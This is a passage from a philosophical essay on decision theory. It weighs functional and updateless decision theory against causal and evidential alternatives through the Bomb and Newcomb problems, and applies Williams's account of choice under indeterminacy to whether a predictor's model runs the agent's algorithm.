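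  - With probability 10⁻²⁴, it errs and plants a bomb. She takes Left and loses B.
- Her policy is to take Right if she sees a bomb.
  - With probability 1 − 10⁻²⁴, the predictor forecasts correctly and plants a bomb. She takes Right and loses $100.
  - With probability 10⁻²⁴, it errs and leaves the box empty. She takes Left and loses nothing.

If the simulation sees an empty box instead, its decision belongs with the agent's decision on seeing an empty box, and both policies lead to a bomb with probability 10⁻²⁴. The expected losses are:

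| Policy on seeing a bomb | Simulation sees a bomb | Simulation sees an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | 10⁻²⁴ × B | 10⁻²⁴ × B |
| Take Right | almost exactly $100 | 10⁻²⁴ × $100 |

If the simulation sees an empty box, paying is better as long as burning to death is worse than losing $100. If it sees a bomb, taking Left is better unless burning is worse than losing about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. Some people would say that it is, but one commenter points out that most people would also refuse $100 to press a button with a one-in-10²⁴ chance of burning them to death, and suspects that Bomb relies on a general difficulty with tiny probabilities. They suggest replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. The policy of taking Left would then have an expected cost of 10⁻²¹ dollars, compared with $100 for paying.

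None of this requires a counterpossible, because the player could adopt either policy and the tree specifies where each leads. Demski adds that the result doesn't depend on any unusual theory. In game theory, taking Left is the best strategy for the tree as a whole, while CDT requires each decision to be best from the point where the player makes it.

However, whoever draws the tree has already assumed that the simulation and the agent choose together. A causal decision theorist could draw a different tree, in which chance plants the bomb with some fixed probability and the agent then responds. On that tree, paying would be better whenever burning is worse than losing $100. People who draw different trees could still agree about every physical event. Putting the two decisions in one information set makes their outputs vary together, as subjunctive dependence does in FDT.

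Few of FDT's supporters would hesitate over this for an exact simulation, but they have no obvious way to draw the tree if the predictor uses a program that only resembles the agent. If they include the program's decision in her information set, it always matches hers, and if they leave it out, it never responds to hers. They could add a chance event that makes the program follow her policy with probability d, but this is the same d that FDT could not determine for similar programs. Demski's definition in *Coherent Care* has the same limitation, because a function from decision procedures to worlds already specifies what would happen under each procedure. Requiring a construction makes the problem's author state the dependence, but doesn't help her find out what it is.

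### Whether to judge by the prior

MacAskill rejects UDT's standard even where it is clear. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act will yield should choose the act that yields the most. In Bomb, the agent knows that Left will burn her and Right will cost $100, so she should choose Right.

MacAskill also gives the example of an agent choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. Her prior was that she prefers avocado, but she has since tasted both and learned that she prefers hummus. He argues that if she maximized expected utility by her prior, she would take the avocado sandwich, although she should obviously take the hummus.

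Demski replies that this confuses acts with policies. Suppose her prior gave avocado a 70% chance of being her favorite, and eating her favorite is worth 1 and the other 0. By her prior, the policy "take avocado whatever I learn" is worth 0.7, and "take whichever I learn is my favorite" is worth 1. UDT therefore recommends hummus once she learns that hummus is her favorite. This answers the objection completely. UDT can use new evidence, and it departs from ordinary updating only when what she would do after one observation affects what happens after another, as in Bomb.

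Demski's reply about Bomb itself is less convincing. He compares an agent who complains about burning to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. But the gambler can't withdraw once the dice have landed, whereas the agent in Bomb can still take Right.

The commenter who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives a closer comparison. A good predictor offers the agent a bet on a fair coin, in which she wins $2 or loses $1. She can refuse to pay if she loses, but the predictor pays her winnings only if it expects she would have paid had she lost. Once she has lost, paying gains her nothing, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should keep her dollar. Agents who follow this principle never collect anything and average $0. Agents who pay average 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.

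MacAskill can accept these figures. He thinks it may be right to become the sort of person who pays, and still wrong to pay. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* similarly holds that decision theory is about which decisions are wise, not which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. The essay on "commitment theory" offers FDT's supporters a compromise along these lines, in which they could treat taking Left as keeping a commitment that it would have been good to make, without calling the act rational. Demski rejects such compromises in *Coherent Care*, because he thinks an agent's decisions should serve a shared purpose and good advice should not make them work against one another.

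This disagreement doesn't make Bomb deeply indeterminate. Once the story specifies what the simulation sees and what the agent values, UDT and Guaranteed Payoffs each give exactly one verdict. The disagreement is about which standard an agent should meet.

### Several players and unsettled mathematics

Demski acknowledges that the tree method doesn't cover games with several players or uncertainty about logical facts. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* extends the method to players who share a utility function. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only her own. For such players, it is an equilibrium for all of them to use UDT, and doing so gives them the highest expected utility available. The essay concludes that a player can adopt UDT without assuming that the others use it.

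That conclusion needs qualifying when several policies are equally good. Suppose two players each press a red or a blue button, and each gets $10 if they press the same color. "Both press red" and "both press blue" are equally good, and UDT gives neither player a reason to expect one rather than the other. A fuller description would have to include how the players break ties.

The extension also doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, because the players value the same outcome differently. An agent facing an exact copy can still draw a one-player tree with her own payoffs, in which her decision occurs twice. But an opponent with her own aims and methods also chooses a policy, and each player's best policy depends on the other's. If both choose before seeing any evidence, neither has learned anything about how the other chooses. Treating the choice as a commitment doesn't help, as the essay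 on "commitment theory" concedes, because an agent facing someone similar but not identical still needs to know what would follow from each commitment.

Mathematical facts cause a different problem. Suppose the predictor settles its bet using a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. The agent wins $2 if the digit is even and loses $1 if it is odd. If her prior gives "even" a probability of q, the policy of paying when she loses is worth 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 dollars, so UDT recommends paying if q is above one third. It therefore recommends paying if her prior treats the digit like a coin toss, but not if her prior already includes the fact that the digit is odd.

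The coin version of the problem specifies a probability, but no chance event decides a digit of pi. Logical induction can supply credences about such facts, but it doesn't determine how much mathematics an agent should do before she fixes her prior. In *Coherent Care*, Demski calls the need for a prior a real drawback of UDT, and lists which mathematical truths the prior should contain among the unsolved questions. EDT needs only the agent's current beliefs, and CDT needs those beliefs and causal information. One remedy he suggests is to make the prior part of the agent's state of mind, alongside her current beliefs. This would specify which prior UDT should use, but not whether that prior is a good one.

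### Dependence as a subjective input

In his most general defense of FDT, Demski compares logical counterfactuals to a Bayesian's prior. No objective fact determines either, yet few people think subjective priors refute expected utility theory. An agent could likewise start with her own view of what depends on her decision function and use FDT to work out what to do given that view.

The comparison is partly right. A theory can be useful without supplying all its inputs, and critics who accept subjective priors need some further reason to reject subjective dependence. But evidence usually brings different priors closer together. Suppose one agent starts by giving heads a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.9, each with only as much confidence as a few tosses would justify. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the first is still at 0.5 and the second has come down to about 0.504. Now suppose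 two agents disagree about whether a similar program would have changed its output if their own program's output had been different. They can watch both programs run a thousand times and learn how often the outputs match, but they never see their own program give an output other than its actual one, so neither has to change her mind.

The freedom also matters more in some problems than in others. In Newcomb's problem, any d above 0.001 favors one-boxing, so an agent who is free to choose d can justify either act. Setting d to zero gives the same answer as CDT, and setting it to the correlation between her choices and the predictions gives the same answer as EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, she is also free to decide that the lesion depends on her decision function, in which case FDT would recommend not smoking.

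FDT's supporters would therefore need to restrict the input. Pragmatic FDT does this by admitting only matches that the agent can find and check. Demski's betting argument would tie counterfactual expectations to conditional ones, which would make FDT behave more like EDT. Demski's concession that greater indeterminacy is worse still applies, however. The comparison with priors shows that depending on a subjective input is not absurd, but FDT also needs a prior, so it has two subjective inputs where EDT has one.

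A formalism that Vanessa Kosoy presented at a 2025 conference makes the extra input explicit. Kosoy represents an FDT problem by a set of policies, a loss for each outcome, and a mapping K that gives a probability distribution over outcomes for each policy. The agent chooses the policy π with the lowest expected loss:

π\* = argminₚᵢ E_K(π)[loss].

In Bomb, if the simulation sees a bomb, K gives "the box is empty and she takes it" a probability of 1 − 10⁻²⁴ under the policy of taking Left and 10⁻²⁴ under the policy of paying. Both policies are compatible with that outcome, since they differ only in what she does if she sees a bomb. Kosoy calls a problem "formally causal" when any two policies give the same probability to every outcome compatible with both, so this version of Bomb isn't formally causal. CDT has the same decision rule, but its mapping represents causal counterfactuals and must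 meet this condition.

Once K is given, FDT is as exact as any of its rivals. But two people who disagree about a similar program will write down different mappings, and the formalism then yields a different verdict for each and provides no basis for choosing between them. Kosoy acknowledges that it is unclear how to give the logical counterfactuals in K a strict meaning, and has proposed a theory that requires less. Its agent has a single belief covering all policies, represented by a set of possible distributions. To evaluate a policy, the agent disregards whatever is inconsistent with following it. Kosoy proves that this theory agrees with FDT if a problem meets a stability condition and the agent faces it enough times. This is a promising way to reduce the number of facts needed, but it doesn't guarantee agreement with FDT for a choice the agent makes only once.

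FDT still constrains the choices of an agent who has to supply K herself. If she takes one box when the other contains $1,000, she must also take one box when the other contains $500 and everything else is the same, because any d large enough to justify the first choice justifies the second. Expected utility theory constrains a gambler in the same way, by ruling out combinations of bets without specifying which horse will win. But FDT's supporters also wanted a theory that recommends one-boxing against a predictor and smoking despite the lesion, and FDT gives those recommendations only to agents whose mappings already distinguish the two cases. An agent who can't decide between two mappings gets no recommendation, because she has to choose one before she can calculate an expected loss.

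## How to choose when the verdict turns on an unsettled matter

An agent can sometimes choose even when an input is unsettled. Suppose someone invents the word "hails" and never decides whether it means heads or tails. It is then indeterminate whether a coin will land hails. But a bet on hails with a fair coin has an even chance of winning on either meaning, so a gambler knows what it is worth. J. Robert G. Williams gives this example in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), but he is mainly interested in harder cases, where the best act depends on how we settle the matter. An unsettled input is a problem for a decision theory only in such cases, and only if the theory can't tell the agent what to do.

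### Alpha and Omega

Williams borrows a machine called the Cabinet from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A man called Alpha goes in, and the machine changes him so much that it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out, Omega, is Alpha. Alpha knows this in advance and cares only about himself. Before he goes in, a broker offers him an investment that costs $100 now and will pay Omega thousands. If he refuses, he can spend the $100 on a last party.

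Williams gives Alpha's life up to the Cabinet a utility of −100. Later years add 100 if Alpha is there to live them, riches add 100 if he is there to enjoy them, and the party adds 10.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse | 10 | −90 |

If the machine instead gave Alpha a 50% chance of surviving, investing would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0 and refusing would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40, so he should invest. But the Cabinet provides no chances for weighting the columns.

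Williams turns to supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness on which an indeterminate claim has several competing interpretations, called sharpenings. Each sharpening makes every claim either true or false. A claim is determinately true if it is true on all sharpenings and determinately false if it is false on all of them. Otherwise, it has no determinate truth value (List, Egré and Dietrich 2026, *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*). "Alpha is Omega" is true on some sharpenings and false on others.

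According to Williams, Alpha's state of mind is a set of credences, one for each sharpening. His credence that he will survive is 1 on the sharpenings where he is Omega and 0 on the others. He should not instead have a single credence of one half. Ordinary uncertainty changes the credences within the set. If Alpha were only 50% confident that he would enter the Cabinet, and sure to survive if he didn't, the credences would be 1 and 0.5.

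Under a rule called Caprice, an act is permissible if it has the highest expected utility on at least one sharpening. So Alpha may invest or refuse, and he may still refuse if the broker offers Omega millions. Williams adds a rule called Randomize, under which Alpha chooses at random, giving each act a probability equal to the share of sharpenings that favor it.

These rules forbid compromise. Suppose a doctor can give a patient an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. If she doesn't know whether the patient is alive, the cheap treatment may be a sensible hedge. But if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, the expensive treatment is best on some sharpenings and giving none is best on the others, so the cheap treatment is impermissible. Williams accepts this result, which will seem wrong to anyone who thinks hedging is reasonable whenever the stakes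 are unclear.

### Consistency over time

Caprice needs a further condition for a series of choices. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to cancel the contract and return half the money, enough for a mediocre party worth 5. Canceling gives Alpha 5 if he is Omega and −95 if he isn't, while keeping it gives him 100 or −100. Each choice is permissible on its own, but if he invests and then cancels, he is 5 worse off on every sharpening than if he had refused at the start.

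Williams proposes keeping a record of the sharpenings not yet ruled out. Each act removes the sharpenings on which it was a mistake. Once Alpha has invested, only the sharpenings on which he is Omega remain, so he must keep the contract. The record can be read as mere bookkeeping or, more boldly, as Alpha having made up his mind that he will survive, although he had no grounds to.

Adam Elga raised a difficulty for this account. Suppose the broker pays Alpha a few dollars, worth 1, to decide in five minutes instead of now. Waiting seems better, since Alpha keeps both options and gains some money. But if he expects to choose at random later, waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56 if he is Omega and 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94 if he isn't. Investing now is better if he is Omega, since it is worth 100, and refusing now is better if he isn't, since it is worth −90. Waiting is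 therefore impermissible on this account.

In one reply, Williams says Alpha should assume he will choose rationally later. On the sharpenings where he is Omega, this means he will invest, so waiting is worth 101. On the others he will refuse, so waiting is worth −89. Waiting is then best on every sharpening. But this requires Alpha to be certain of his later choice on each sharpening, even though he knows its chance is one half.

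### Newcomb's problem on each sharpening

MacAskill's argument in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* implies that there may be no fact about whether a predictor's model runs the agent's algorithm. Suppose both answers are admissible. If the model runs her algorithm, assume for simplicity that the predictor is perfect. If it doesn't, her choice makes no difference to box B, which is full with probability p.

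| | The model runs her algorithm | The model does not run it |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| FDT recommends | One box | Both boxes |

FDT's verdict depends on how the unsettled matter is resolved, so under Caprice the agent may take one box or both. FDT can therefore be applied even when the facts it needs are missing, but its supporters wanted a theory on which taking both boxes is a mistake.

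The Randomize rule suits this problem less well. Suppose 70% of the sharpenings favor one-boxing, so the agent takes one box with probability 0.7. Even an exact copy of her would randomize independently, so their choices would match only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Following the rule therefore prevents the predictor from being perfect on the sharpenings that favored one-boxing.

The consistency condition does carry over. Suppose the predictor forecasts whether the agent will leave with both boxes. She takes only B, and at the door someone offers her the other box for $500. If she accepts, she is $500 worse off on either sharpening than if she had taken both boxes at the start. By taking only B, she ruled out the sharpenings on which that was a mistake, so she must decline.

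Sharpenings also help explain why MacAskill finds it implausible that a slight change in a regularity on its way to becoming a predictor could switch FDT's verdict. Suppose his series has 100 admissible places to draw the line. The verdict switches somewhere on every sharpening, but for any two neighboring cases, at least 99 of the 100 sharpenings put the switch elsewhere, so each possible switch looks wrong. Williams gives the same explanation of why people deny that a sharp line separates two almost identical shades of red and orange. But an agent who meets these predictors one by one still has to switch somewhere, and the facts of the cases don't determine where.

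### When every sharpening agrees

Changing the sum in the transparent box can make the indeterminacy irrelevant. If the box holds $x, one-boxing is better by $1,000,000 − $x when the model runs her algorithm, and two-boxing is better by $x when it doesn't.

| Transparent box | The model runs her algorithm | The model does not run it | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | One box | Both boxes | Either |
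| $1,200,000 | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| A debt of $1,000 | One box | One box | One box |

FDT has a determinate verdict when the box holds $1,200,000 or a debt, even though it is still indeterminate what the model runs. But CDT gives the same verdicts. FDT assigns the same values as CDT on any sharpening where only the agent's physical act depends on her decision function. So if such a sharpening is admissible, FDT permits whatever CDT recommends and can never require an agent to depart from CDT.

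FDT's supporters therefore have to exclude that sharpening, at least for some predictors. They have a good case when the predictor uses an exact copy of the agent, since any consistent interpretation of one machine applies equally to the other. When the predictor uses a program that is only similar to the agent, they could let the sharpenings differ over d, the probability that the forecast follows the agent's function. Suppose the admissible values of d run from 0.2 to 0.9. With $1,000 in the transparent box, one-boxing is better by $199,000 to $899,000, so it is determinately right, and CDT is determinately wrong by FDT's standards. With $500,000 in the box, one-boxing is $300,000 worse if d is 0.2 and $400,000 better if d is 0.9, so either choice is permissible.

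In the standard problem, FDT's supporters therefore need to rule out only values of 0.001 or below, but the two-module example showed that a similar program can leave zero as a possible value.

### A probability that the dependence holds

Many people would handle the problem differently, by assigning a probability q to the claim that the forecast depends on the agent's function. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing is better by $999,000 if the claim is true and worse by $1,000 if it is false, so its average advantage is

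q × $999,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

She should take one box if q is above 0.001. At q = 0.01, one-boxing is $9,000 better than two-boxing. Unlike under Caprice, the size of the prize matters. With a billion dollars in box B, the threshold falls to one in a million.

The threshold is the same as for the shrewd judge, but there d measured how often the judge's forecasts followed people's reasoning. If MacAskill is right, there is no such fact for q to measure. Williams (2017) observes in *Indeterminate Oughts* that someone who is uncertain about a claim can wonder about it and look for evidence, but that both seem out of place once they know there is no fact of the matter. If an indeterminate claim is neither true nor false, Williams thinks they should have no confidence in it or in its negation. They would then give zero credence both to the dependence holding and to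 its not holding, so the credence-weighted value of each act would be $0, just as CDT's simplest formula gave the untaken bet a value of zero.

One reply is that q measures a degree of truth. On some theories of vagueness, "this patch is red" can be true to degree 0.6, and a rational person's confidence in it should then be 0.6. It might likewise be true to a degree that one program runs another's algorithm, which would suit programs that merely resemble each other. If that degree is 0.6, one-boxing is better by $599,000. An earlier draft of Williams's paper, *Decision making under indeterminacy* (2013), argues that degrees of truth are the best justification for acting on a threshold of this kind, at least in Alpha's case.

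Degrees of truth replace the usual division of claims into true and false. Williams (2014), in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, holds that anyone who revises logic or truth must also revise the theory of rational belief and decision. This approach also needs an account of what fixes the degree. It could be the share of sharpenings on which the claim is true, but there may be infinitely many sharpenings, and then the share depends on how one weights them. Two people could weight them differently without disagreeing about either program. With the usual sums in the boxes, nearly any weighting puts q above the threshold of 0.001, but with $500,000 in the transparent box the threshold is one half, and the choice of weights could change the verdict.

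Another reply is that people can have credences about unsettled matters, and already do. Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron think the future is open, so that nothing yet settles whether floods will stop tomorrow's trains, but they see no reason to revise our ordinary uncertainty about it. However, we will find out tomorrow whether the trains run, while nothing that happens later will show whether the model ran the agent's algorithm.

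The agent's doubt about MacAskill's premise is a more promising source for q. Suppose she is 99% confident that there is no fact about what the model runs, and 1% confident that there is a fact and that the model runs her algorithm. She then has ordinary uncertainty within each sharpening, as Alpha does when he is unsure whether he will enter the Cabinet. Her credence that the dependence holds is 1 on one sharpening and 0.01 on the other. Both are above 0.001, so one-boxing is better on every sharpening. An agent who accepts FDT therefore needs to be extremely confident in MacAskill's premise for two-boxing to be permissible with the usual sums. This argument depends on the large prize and would fail if the transparent box held $20,000.

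### The same methods for EDT and CDT

Sharpenings give EDT little help with acts of probability zero. An agent who is certain that she will take the $5 bill could treat each coherent expectation about taking the $10 bill as a sharpening, including one on which it is counterfeit and she gets nothing. Caprice then permits taking the $5 unless she finds a reason to exclude that sharpening. Averaging has the same difficulty. If she gives weight q to the $10 bill being genuine, taking it is worth 10q dollars, so she should take it when q is above one half. But no fact about her or the bill determines q, since she can be certain that the bill is genuine and still expect to get nothing on the supposition that she takes it.

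CDT does better with the untaken bet, in which the agent would pay $100 for a chance of winning $1. She would have lost money however the coin landed, so declining is better on every sharpening. CDT therefore avoids the absurd value of zero without relying on the coin's chances.

However, choosing by sharpenings permits too much when the price is lower. If a ticket costs $0.60 and pays $1 on heads, buying it gains $0.40 on some sharpenings and loses $0.60 on the others, so Caprice permits her to buy it. But the coin is fair, so the ticket is worth only $0.50. A probability works better here. The objection to q doesn't apply, because the coin had a definite chance of landing heads even if there is no fact about how it would have landed.

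Sharpenings become useful again when there is no fact about which of two coins she would have tossed, one with a 0.5 chance of heads or one with a 0.6 chance. A ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth $0.50 on one sharpening and $0.60 on the other, so she should buy it at $0.45 and decline it at $0.65. At a price between $0.50 and $0.60, she may do either.

Caprice does worse on Gallow's bet about whether a miracle happens. It permits an agent who is certain that no miracle ever happens to take bet B and win $1, although bet A would certainly pay her $10, because B is better on the sharpening where the laws would have been different. CDT's supporters need an account of supposition that excludes this sharpening, since a rule for choosing among sharpenings cannot correct one that should not have been admissible.
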